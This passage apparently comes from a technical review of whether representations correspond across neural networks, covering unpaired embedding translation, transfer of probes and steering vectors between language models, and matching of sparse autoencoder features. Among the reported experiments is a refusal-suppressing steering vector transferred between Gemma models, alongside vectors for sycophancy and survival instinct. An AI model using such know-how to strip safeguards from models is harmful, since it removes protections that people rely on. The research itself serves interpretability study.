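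For example, suppose a vision model puts cats and dogs at a distance of 1, cats and aeroplanes at 4, and dogs and aeroplanes at 5. A language model has three unlabelled categories, with distances of 1.2 between X and Y, 4.3 between X and Z, and 4.9 between Y and Z. If X is cats, Y is dogs and Z is aeroplanes, the squared differences add up to 0.14. Swapping cats and dogs gives 1.34, and every pairing that misplaces the aeroplanes gives more than 18. The correct pairing has the smallest total, but a little noise could make the method confuse cats with dogs. It would take much more noise to confuse either with aeroplanes.

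The search quickly becomes difficult as categories are added. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, and a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 categories. Accuracy also varied widely with the choice of categories, so the researchers developed a way to choose subsets that were likely to be matchable. They compared 33 vision models with 27 language models on four datasets and found better-than-chance matchings for many of these small problems. This shows that some sets of categories are arranged similarly enough in both kinds of model to be matched, but it doesn't show how common such sets are, because the researchers selected them for being matchable. The method also requires images already grouped by category.

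A match between images and text is not always a product of learning. In one control, the researchers shuffled a growing share of the image-caption pairs, and agreement between the two tables fell steadily. The same happened with untrained networks. Simple features of the data might explain this, since pictures of related scenes often share colours and their captions often share words.

### Images and captions without categories

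GeoWarP, which Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues introduced in 2026, no longer needs categories. It starts by matching clusters, as mini-vec2vec does, but uses a better solver. It then alternates between assigning each image in a batch to a different caption and fitting a rotation to the assigned pairs. The images and captions come from separate halves of a dataset, so none of the captions belongs to any of the images.

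Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, GeoWarP's misranking rate averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and nearly 0.5 for vec2vec. With 40,504 test captions, this means that on average about 6,200 wrong captions were closer to an image than the right one was. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched pairs, the number is about 24. GeoWarP therefore finds roughly the right region of the space rather than the right caption, which is enough for some classification. On the ten categories of CIFAR-10, one pair of models reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 method.

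GeoWarP still worked for most pairs of models when the images and captions came from different datasets, although the average misranking rate rose to 0.236. Balestriero and LeCun used the original code to reproduce its results for one text encoder. With their own text JEPA, the misranking rate fell to 0.018 and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 86.0%, consistent with the JEPA's higher neighbour score.

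CKA predicted GeoWarP's success better than the mutual nearest-neighbour score did, explaining 73% of the variation in misranking across pairs of vision and language models, compared with 40%. Despite the doubts about CKA, its score therefore seems to capture the coarse, global structure that a search without matched examples relies on.

### Why a search without pairs fails

A failed search does not prove that two representations have different shapes. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on 21 pairs of vision and language models with five random seeds each, and counted a run as a failure if the misranking rate exceeded 0.05. They averaged accuracy over ten image classification datasets.

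| Method | Misranking rate | Failures out of 105 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 | 3.2% |
| Conneau and colleagues' method | 0.431 | 105 | 3.5% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 | 6.2% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 19.6% |
| Rotation fitted on 41,391 matched pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 24.7% |

Yin and colleagues' own method, ConsensusAlign, runs all the vision models on the same images and combines their activations into one representation. It does the same for the language models with a set of texts, then uses GeoWarP's procedure to connect the two combined representations. Each model needs only a rotation into its group's combined representation, which can be computed from the inputs the group shares. The combined representations had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any single pair of models. The method still uses no image-caption pairs,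 but it requires access to several encoders of each kind, which someone with a stolen database might not have.

The success of the combined search shows that in many of its failed runs, GeoWarP missed a good map that existed. In 44 of the 48 failed runs that had done clearly better than chance, ConsensusAlign's map scored higher on GeoWarP's objective than the map GeoWarP had found, so a better search would have helped. In 15 of 17 runs near chance, however, the wrong map scored higher on the objective, so more searching would not have helped.

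The second problem was worse in specialised fields. GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign both did no better than chance at matching radiology images with their reports and molecules with their descriptions. Rotations fitted on matched pairs reached misranking rates of 0.15 and 0.056, so a useful translation existed in both cases, but maps no better than guessing scored higher on the objective. Schnaus and colleagues likewise found that six of 14 scientific and medical pairs were close to chance, including galaxy images with spectra, although some of their samples had fewer than 200 items.

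Translating between very different languages seems to be less of a problem for sentence encoders than it was for word vectors. With five sentence encoders for English and five for Chinese, ConsensusAlign had a misranking rate of 0.0018, close to the 0.0015 for a rotation fitted on matched sentences. But all the sentences came from TED talks, so this doesn't show that the method works on different kinds of text.

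Checking whether a map is right is also hard without matched pairs. CKA can't be used, because computing it requires matched inputs. Yin and colleagues propose checking whether maps fitted between other encoders pair up the same items. On photographs with captions, this separated failed maps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.974. However, the right threshold differed between datasets, and one chosen on the original photographs rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another collection.

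### Finding the right item and keeping the information

Picking the right text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, since 2¹³ is 8,192. An embedding of 768 numbers can hold far more, so a translation could have a perfect top-1 score and still lose most of what the embedding encoded.

Dar's results suggest how large the gap might be. After the common average was removed, the cosine between translated and true embeddings was only 0.49 to 0.71, even though the top-1 score was at least 0.96. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the highest among 8,191 random candidates would be about 0.13. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore high enough for retrieval, although the margin is smaller for real texts, which are more alike than random directions. The squared cosine is the share of the true embedding's squared length that lies along the translated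 one. By this measure, the translations captured only about a quarter to a half of what distinguished each text from the average. The rest may be quirks of the target encoder that carry no information about the text, or it may include facts that someone would want to read.

In at least one case, translation lost information. When Jha and colleagues compared GTE's embeddings of medical records with E5's without translation, the right record ranked first 98% of the time. After vec2vec translated them, it ranked first only 54% of the time, although their average cosine similarity to the target embeddings rose from 0.69 to 0.86. The translation had made different patients' records harder to tell apart.

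Schnaus and colleagues found a similar loss of detail between text and images. They used GeoWarP to translate captions into a vision model's space and generated pictures from the results. A second model then used only the picture to answer questions about what each caption described. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 84% for real photographs and 27% for pictures from an arbitrary map. The pictures often showed the right kind of scene but lacked its details. Some of that loss may come from the image generator, which was trained on a narrower set of photographs.

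A better test for text would use candidates that differ in a single fact, such as two medical records that are identical except for a dose of 5 or 50 milligrams. If the target encoder's own embeddings distinguish the two records, the test would check whether the translated embedding is closer to the right one. Probes trained on the target encoder's embeddings could test many such facts at once. Running the same test on a linear map fitted with matched examples would show how much of any loss comes from the lack of pairs. Translating an embedding there and back would not replace this test, because any invertible matrix, even a random one, recovers the original embedding when paired with its inverse.

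## Whether a translated concept does the same work in the receiving model

Matching a translated embedding to its source text among thousands of candidates shows that it still identifies the text, but not that another network could use it. If someone translates the "cat" direction from one language model and adds it to a second model's activations, the second model may or may not start writing about cats. Anyone reusing probes, which detect a concept, or steering vectors, which make a model express one, on a new model needs to know whether they still work after translation. Probes and steering vectors need separate tests because, even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept can work poorly for steering.

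### Reading and causing within one model

Suppose a network E processes the same pet photographs as network A. E's first number is the sum of A's two numbers, and its second number equals A's second.

| Photograph | Network A | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cat | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Outdoor cat | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Indoor dog | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Outdoor dog | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Adding (2, 0) in E turns each dog into a cat without changing the setting. But E's first number is a poor probe for cats, because it is zero for both outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The best probe, with weights (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Used as a steering vector, the same direction would also change the setting. Adding (1, −1) to the indoor dog gives (1, 0), which in A's coordinates is a cat halfway between indoors and outdoors.

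Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their main concepts were whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. For each, they computed a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ, the usual steering vector. A smaller λ corrects for variation that has nothing to do with the concept, which makes a better probe. In network E, the direction turns from (1, 0) for large λ, through (2, −1) at λ = 1, to (1, −1) as λ approaches zero.

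Stronger steering changes a model's predictions more overall, so the comparison used strengths at which each direction changed predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ. The gap was smaller for sentiment, but mainly because the probe and the steering prompts used different texts. In Gemma, Δμ was barely better than guessing as a probe (AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), but it still steered the model.

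### The two transfer rules

Moving a direction from model A to model B requires maps between their activations. Suppose an affine map takes A's activations to B's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector δ changes h_A to h_A + δ. The translated activation then changes by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

so the steering vector moves forward through the matrix M, and the constant b cancels.

A probe computes a weighted sum w·h_A. In model B, only h_B is available, so one needs the reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting it gives

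w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe's weights in B are therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original weights. The last term is the same for every input, so it only shifts the threshold. This rule is equivalent to translating each of B's activations back into A's coordinates and running the original probe there.

In the example, M replaces the first number with the sum of both, and N subtracts the second number from the first. A's steering vector (2, 0) correctly stays (2, 0) in E, while A's cat probe (1, 0) correctly becomes (1, −1). Applying the probe rule to the steering vector would give (2, −2), which turns the indoor dog at (0, 1) into an outdoor cat at (2, −1). For a rotation, the two rules give the same result because the transpose of a rotation's inverse is the rotation itself.

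The choice of rule matters in real models too. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma, the probes kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but at most 17% under the steering rule. Steering vectors taken out of Gemma kept 62% to 81% of their effect under the steering rule, but at most 7% under the probe rule. Between Llama and Qwen, the wrong rule did much less damage.

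### Transfers within a model family

The first language-model experiments moved directions between smaller and larger versions of the same model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps each way between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They fitted each map to the other model's activations rather than to a task, which avoids the arbitrary pairings that can occur in stitching. They also added a term to the training objective that encouraged the two maps to be inverses of each other.

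To check the maps, they used them to feed the output of the smaller model's early layers into the larger model's late layers, then measured the loss on next-word prediction. For GPT-2, the joined model had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the smaller model alone (3.07) and worse than the larger one (2.77). For Gemma, the joined model's loss was 3.28, worse than that of either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The translation evidently lacked much of the information that the larger Gemma's late layers need.

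Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight classification tasks and applied them, without retraining, to activations translated from Pythia-160m. The probes were about as accurate as those trained on Pythia-160m itself.

Steering with translated vectors gave mixed results. The researchers computed the difference between a Gemma model's average activations for another language and its average activations for English. They then translated this vector and used it to try to make the other Gemma model answer English prompts in that language. The translated vector worked as well as the receiving model's own vector for some languages and hardly worked for others, and few languages fell in between. It tended to work better for more common languages. One likely reason is that the maps were fitted to minimise average error on general web text, and a direction used mainly for a rare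 language contributes little to that error. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation for such transfers in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that if two models share training data and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), an affine map connects some layer of one to some layer of the other. On their account, both models use the same large set of features, and each projects it into its own smaller space. If the same features are active with the same strength in both, one linear step maps the first model's representation up to the shared space, and another maps it down to the second model's space.

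A map between models can only be approximate when their activations differ in size. Activations have 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the output of any affine map from the smaller model to the larger one is constant along at least 1,280 independent directions. A steering vector is a single direction, so it can still work after translation even if much of the other information is lost.

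Bello and colleagues tested this by moving steering vectors between the two Gemma models. A refusal-suppressing vector translated in either direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own. GPT-4.1 judged 15 sampled answers at each steering strength. They also steered the larger model on multiple-choice questions about its own behaviour, once with its own vector and once with a translated one. The model's preferences under the two vectors were highly correlated on most tasks.

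That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the same model's answers to the same questions. Without steering, the two conditions would be identical and the correlation perfect. The refusal test is better evidence because the model's behaviour had to change. Bello and colleagues also added the map's constant to each translated steering vector, although it should cancel, so every translated vector contains a component unrelated to its concept.

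They also describe concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), which mainly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones. Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data that defined the steering vectors. A flexible map trained this way could learn the concept itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the two models share. Their affine results are a reason not to assume that the Gemma results hold generally.

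### A map fitted on output words alone

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models using a linear map fitted without any activations. Their method, Emb2Emb, fits the map between the output vectors that the two models use to score 100,000 tokens, then applies it to steering vectors from the middle layers.

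The method relies on the residual stream. Adding a token's output vector to the final activation raises that token's score, and part of a vector added earlier in the stream should remain at the end. A steering vector that works by promoting certain words could therefore transfer through a map between word vectors. Some steering vectors lie near related words. In Llama 3, for example, the reverse of a vector for short-term thinking had "wait" and "future" among its neighbours.

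Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and the survival instinct, from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8B version. In most cases, a translated vector changed the probability of the relevant multiple-choice answer much as the 8B model's own vector did. Toxicity vectors also transferred between GPT-2 models of different sizes, where the researchers subtracted them to make the generated text less toxic.

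This success is informative because Emb2Emb, strictly speaking, translates steering vectors by the wrong rule. Output vectors are used to compute scores from the activation, so they transform as probes do. In the pet example, a map fitted on output vectors would translate the steering vector (2, 0) from A to E as (2, −2), the mistake described above. The method can work only if the two models' activations are related by something close to a rotation, at least in the directions that matter. Llama 3 and GPT-2 probably meet this condition, since the angles between output vectors are similar across most sizes in each family. The angles are much less similar across sizes of Gemma 2, where Lee and colleagues did not test transfer.

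### Probes and steering vectors across families

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes with steering vectors on the same pairs of models, which none of these experiments did. Their three models come from different families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts unrelated to the concepts, so the maps could not learn the concepts from labels. The table shows the share of the receiver's own performance that each translated direction kept. For probes, this is the share of the AUROC above 0.5. For steering, it is the share of the effect that the receiver's own Δμ has, with side effects held equal.

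| Sender → receiver | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a direction as strongly shared if it kept 80% or more and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector fell between the two thresholds. Only the translation of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counts as sharing the probe but not the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency in three models.

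Part of the difference comes from the AUROC scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, and near that ceiling a large loss of separation lowers the score only slightly. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and translation reduces the standardised distance between the two groups by 30%, the AUROC falls only to about 0.91, so the probe keeps 86% of its above-chance performance. Measured by standardised distance, the translated probes kept 65% to 79% of their original separation, which still exceeds the steering figure in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

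A third concept supports the tendency. Sadeghi and Becker translated the direction that separates questions about obscure facts a model can answer from those it can't. The translated probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. When used to steer the receiving model to say it doesn't know, the translated directions had 30% to 79% of the effect of the receiver's own. Steering kept less than probing in all six model pairs, on either scale.

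The maps may cause some of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiver's activations on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. The map from Gemma to Qwen explained the least, 13% on truthfulness, yet the steering vector it translated still had 69% of the usual effect. So a map can miss most of what distinguishes one text from another and still translate one chosen concept fairly well, which makes successful steering poor evidence that the map preserved the rest of the activation.

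A translated direction also doesn't have to resemble the receiver's own to be effective. For sentiment, the vectors translated into Gemma were no closer to Gemma's Δμ than vectors computed from shuffled labels, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but they still had about 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker's explanation is that most of Gemma's Δμ lies along directions that don't carry the concept, which the translated vectors leave out.

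### The Jacobian lens

A sentiment vector tests only one concept, but Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow tested hundreds at once in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They used the Jacobian lens to give every word its own direction inside the model.

The lens starts from the effect of a small change at one layer. If someone adds a small vector δ to the activations there, the final activation changes by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. J depends on the text, so the lens uses an average over many texts and positions. If u is a word's output vector, the word's score changes by

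u·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)·δ

The word's lens vector is v = Jᵀu. For a given length, a change to the activation raises the word's score most if it points along v. For example, if J has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and u is (1, 0), then v is (1, 0.5). Adding 0.1 to the activation's first number raises the word's score by 0.1, and adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 0.05.

Because v maps the activation to a score, it changes coordinates as a probe does, even though Murphy and Brostow use it to steer. The method therefore also depends on the models' representations differing by approximately a rotation.

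They fitted a rotation on the lens vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. The test covered 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. With the rotated vector at the middle layers, the receiver ranked the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time. The rate was 98.2% with the receiver's own vector and 91.7% with the best linear map.

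Making a model say one word is a weak test, so they also compared the effects on other words. A push towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For each test word, they recorded how the push changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, then subtracted each push's average effect and each word's average change. They then computed the rank correlation between the effects of the rotated vector and those of the receiver's own vector.

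| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |

The rotation therefore achieved about 92% of what the best linear map did. Most of the remaining gap closed when Murphy and Brostow also rescaled each model's directions by how much they vary. The third row is close to what Emb2Emb does. At early layers, such a map fell below 0.5, while linear maps between lens vectors stayed at about 0.85. Output vectors alone seem to be a rough substitute for information about the intermediate layers.

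These correlations compare the effects of two steering vectors on the same receiver, so they don't show that steering has the same effect in the sender. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own lens vectors, the side effects in models from different families had a rank correlation of only about 0.44 to 0.51. With vectors made from average activations, it was 0.62 to 0.68. The translated "dog" direction thus has roughly the same effect as the receiver's own "dog" direction, but the two models' associations with "dog" differ a good deal.

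Murphy and Brostow tested a translation on directions quite unlike those used to fit it. They fitted a rotation to the activations for individual words, then used it to move vectors for seven personality traits between instruction-tuned models. The translated vectors shifted every testable trait in the right direction and had, on average, 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. That is similar to Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, but much lower than the results for single words.

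### Why a rotation might be enough

If training fixed a representation only up to an invertible linear map, as the theorem about equal outputs allows, there would be no reason to expect rotations to work this well. To explain why they do, Murphy and Brostow point to the step where the model divides the residual stream vector by its length. The model's weights can compensate for a rotation before this step, but not for a stretch.

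For example, suppose one doubles the first number of every activation. Then (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), which the model rescales to (1, 0), and (0, 1) stays as it is, so the only matrix that keeps both right is the one that changes nothing. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which the model rescales to (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71), and that matrix can't correct the error.

This makes the angles within each model meaningful, but the angles in two models could still differ. Ignoring overall scale, two sets of lens vectors differ only by a rotation exactly when their tables of inner products match. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the tables match approximately because the models learned the same relations from the same world. They have not tested this explanation, and similar training text could also make the tables match.

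### From words to images

The same procedure can move a word from a language model into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the language model's lens vectors for two words, such as "elephant" minus "dog", and rotated it into Qwen3-VL's image-processing layers. When shown photographs of the second object (the dog, in this example), Qwen3-VL named the first 87% of the time, compared with 99% when they used its own vectors.

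The translated vector changed more than the name the model gave the object. On questions whose answers differ between the two objects, such as whether the object is alive or has wheels, the model answered as it would for the new object 74% of the time. Writing the new word into the prompt achieved this at most 21% of the time. However, the translated vector also made the model name the new object for 26% of plain grey images, so in some cases it overrode the content of the image.

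Simple word statistics account for part of the result. Qwen3-VL named the new object 51% of the time when given rotated GloVe vectors, which encode how often words occur near each other. The image generator SDXL produced the new object in 43% of images with rotated GloVe vectors, compared with 55% with rotated lens vectors and 89% with its own. The lens vectors carried more information than word co-occurrence does, though in SDXL the difference was modest.

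Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text. A harder test used 19 image classifiers trained only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names, leaving out close relatives of the test classes, and tested it on 120 others. Adding a word's rotated vector increased the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. This worked to some extent in all 437 pairs of models, and also in the opposite direction, from classifier to language model.

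On a logarithmic scale, the rotated vectors had only 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors from language model to classifier, and 20% in reverse. The best linear map, which isn't limited to rotation, did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. About two-thirds of the increase in a class's score also went to its siblings, the classes in the same narrow category. The intended class beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So the translation carries some information about the specific class, but most of its effect is on the broader category, much as Koepke and colleagues would predict.

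Rotations between video classifiers did much better. A rotated vector for an action left out of the fit made the receiver choose that action for 48% to 68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled rotations. The classifiers had different designs but had learned the same classes from the same kind of data.

The approach also depends on what a network learned to output. When Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels, the lens vectors matched those of language models less well than lens vectors from versions whose layers had random weights. The activations still matched fairly well. Networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar without sharing directions that push towards named categories.

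### Mixed results across architectures

Two other studies from 2026 found less encouraging results for transfer between unrelated language models. Agarwal moved steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the translated vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the receivers' own vectors. The difference is not significant (p = 0.14), so there is no good evidence that translated vectors work better.

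There isn't strong evidence that translated vectors work as well as the receivers' own. A baseline scored 65.7%, so the receivers' own vectors added only a little over two percentage points. Because this gain is so small, the experiment can hardly distinguish a good translation from a poor one. It also measures only whether steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair, not how large the effect was.

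In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) moved whole activations between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The trained models were more alike than untrained ones, particularly on the neighbour score. But whether a translated activation could influence the receiver's generated text depended on the architecture. Cárdenas Piepereit interprets the successes as transfer of the "representational vehicle, not of meaning". In other words, an activation from one model can affect another's output without the second treating it as the same content.

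That caution is fair when influence is the only evidence. The side-effect profiles and the questions about wheels and legs are harder to dismiss this way, because a vector with the wrong content would be unlikely to produce so many correct answers to related questions. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a translated activation for France made another model answer "Paris", is also harder to dismiss.

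### How the studies do on the four tests

The table applies the four tests of preserved meaning to the main experiments.

| Study | Same inputs | Same neighbours | Same effect | New kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Passes for probes | Not tested | Passes for some languages | Partly |
| Bello and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly passes | Partly |
| Lee and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly passes | Partly |
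| Sadeghi and Becker | Mostly passes | Not tested | Partly | Partly |
| Murphy and Brostow, between language models | Not tested | Words only | Mostly passes for words | Passes for new words, partly for traits |
| Murphy and Brostow, language models and text-free classifiers | Not tested | Words only | Weak | Weak |

Agarwal's results don't settle whether a translated concept has an equal effect in the receiving model, and Cárdenas Piepereit's show an equal effect only for some architectures. No study translated a varied set of inputs and checked whether each input kept the same neighbours. Murphy and Brostow came closest, but they compared the arrangement of words' lens vectors rather than the arrangement of inputs.

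"Partly" in the last column means that the researchers fitted the map on general text or single words and then used it for a concept it had not been fitted to. The map therefore can't have simply learned the concept, but the original direction could still have tracked the wrong thing. Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested their truthfulness directions on a single dataset, TruthfulQA. If the true answers there tend to sound more cautious than the false ones, a probe could detect caution in one model, keep 90% of its performance in another, and fail in both on a cautiously worded lie. Testing the original probe in its own model and the translated probe in the other on such lies would show whether a failure came from the translation or from the probe.

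## Whether individual features correspond across networks

A map can translate between two networks even if no single part of one has a counterpart in the other. In the pet example, each of network B's neurons mixes the animal and the setting, so its correlation with either of network A's neurons is only 0.71 in absolute value. This mismatch matters to someone who has labelled thousands of features in one model and wants to apply the labels to another, but not to someone translating a whole activation or one direction such as sentiment.

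### Single neurons

Researchers first looked for counterparts among individual neurons. *Convergent Learning* (Li et al., 2015) paired neurons that responded to the same inputs in networks of the same design trained from different starting values. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for units common to a collection of vision models.

Few neurons match across language models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2024 study of GPT-2 models trained from different starting values found 1% to 5% of neurons to be universal. Wang, Ge and colleagues themselves compared a transformer with Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running state, and found almost no similarity between neurons.

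The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Two networks could then represent the same concepts but spread them differently over their neurons.

### How an autoencoder's features are paired

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. For an activation x, it computes

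f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df

Here f has one entry per feature, often tens of thousands, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all entries of f at zero, either by penalising active features or by allowing only the k strongest.

To pair features across two models, researchers run both models on the same text and correlate the features' strengths. Suppose a feature in the first model has strengths 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 2 on the six words "the cat sat near a dog". In the second model, a feature with strengths 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 3 correlates with it at 0.93, while a feature that responds only to "dog" correlates with it at 0.29. The feature with the 0.93 correlation is the better match, and it and the first model's feature probably both represent animals.

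### Comparing separately trained dictionaries

Wang and colleagues used this method on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. They trained a 24,576-feature autoencoder for each layer of each model, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature over a million tokens. The best correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had one above 0.95. Matching features were usually at about the same relative depth in the two models.

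For comparison, the average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from a different seed (the number that sets the random starting values and the order of the data). So changing the architecture lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did.

There was no shuffled control, however, and the search covered about 590,000 Mamba features, twice as many as in the second Pythia. A feature that fires equally on just two tokens of the sample correlates at 0.71 with any feature that fires on only one of them, so with this many candidates, some rare features may have matched by chance. Chance can't explain high correlations between features that fire often.

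*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs features by correlation, then compares how the paired directions are arranged in the two dictionaries, using shuffled controls. For example, it tests whether the features for "king" and "queen" have the same relation in both. The comparison uses a form of canonical correlation, which ignores most stretching, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares distances.

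For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the canonical correlation was 0.70, against 0.009 with shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, against 0.0004. The two arrangements of features therefore match fairly well up to a linear map, but much less well in which features are close together. Some groups of related features also matched. The 24 emotion features in two Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. In two Gemma models, country features scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

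These scores cover only the feature pairs left after filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs that had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. The filter tends to keep features tied to particular words, and those features are probably the easiest to match.

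They also compared autoencoders for a trained Pythia-70m with autoencoders for a copy with random weights. The scores were very low and only 1% of pairs passed the filter, which suggests that the matches depend on what the model learned and not just on patterns in the text. But these autoencoders were trained on little data, and with similar ones only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even between trained models.

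### The same network can give different features

All these comparisons assume that an autoencoder finds the features a network really has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can each learn many features that the other does not, even when they differ only in their random seeds.

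The pet example shows how this can happen. One dictionary for network A might contain the features "cat", "dog", "indoor" and "outdoor". Another dictionary for the same network might have one feature for each kind of photograph, such as "indoor cat". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most two active features, so if training allows two, it doesn't favor either one. Yet if the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the best match for "cat" in the second dictionary has a correlation of only 0.58 with it. Someone who didn't know that both dictionaries came from the same network might conclude that they described networks with different concepts.

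Two studies measured both this effect and the differences between models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models from different families, each with one to two billion parameters. The table shows the typical correlation between a feature and its best match (an average for Wang and colleagues, a median for Ognev and colleagues).

| Autoencoders compared | Wang and colleagues | Ognev and colleagues |
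|---|---|---|
| Same model, different autoencoder seeds | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Same design, different model seeds | 0.76 | – |
| Different models | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Even the top row is well below 1, so a good part of the mismatch between models comes from the autoencoders, and by Wang and colleagues' figures, most of it does. The much lower 0.45 probably reflects a harder comparison, since those four models have different tokenizers and training data, and the search covered only one layer of each. Seeds alone can't explain the drop from 0.77 to 0.45. But the drop doesn't show that the models have different concepts, because small differences between their activations could also lead the autoencoders to divide up the same content differently.

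How closely features appear to correspond also depends on the quality of the autoencoders. When Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders on Pythia-70m with different seeds and relatively little data, the canonical correlation at the same layer averaged only 0.376, compared with 0.94 for a tiny one-layer model.

### One dictionary for several models

If separate dictionaries divide up the same content differently, one solution is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision models. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model turns that model's activation into features. Each model's decoder is then trained to reconstruct its own model's activation from those features.

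SharedSAE does something similar for language models, with 32,768 shared features and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Because the tokenizers differ, Ognev and colleagues first cut the text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models. In half of the training steps, the models' encoders jointly determine which 128 features are active, and in the other half a single model's encoder does. Each model's features must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

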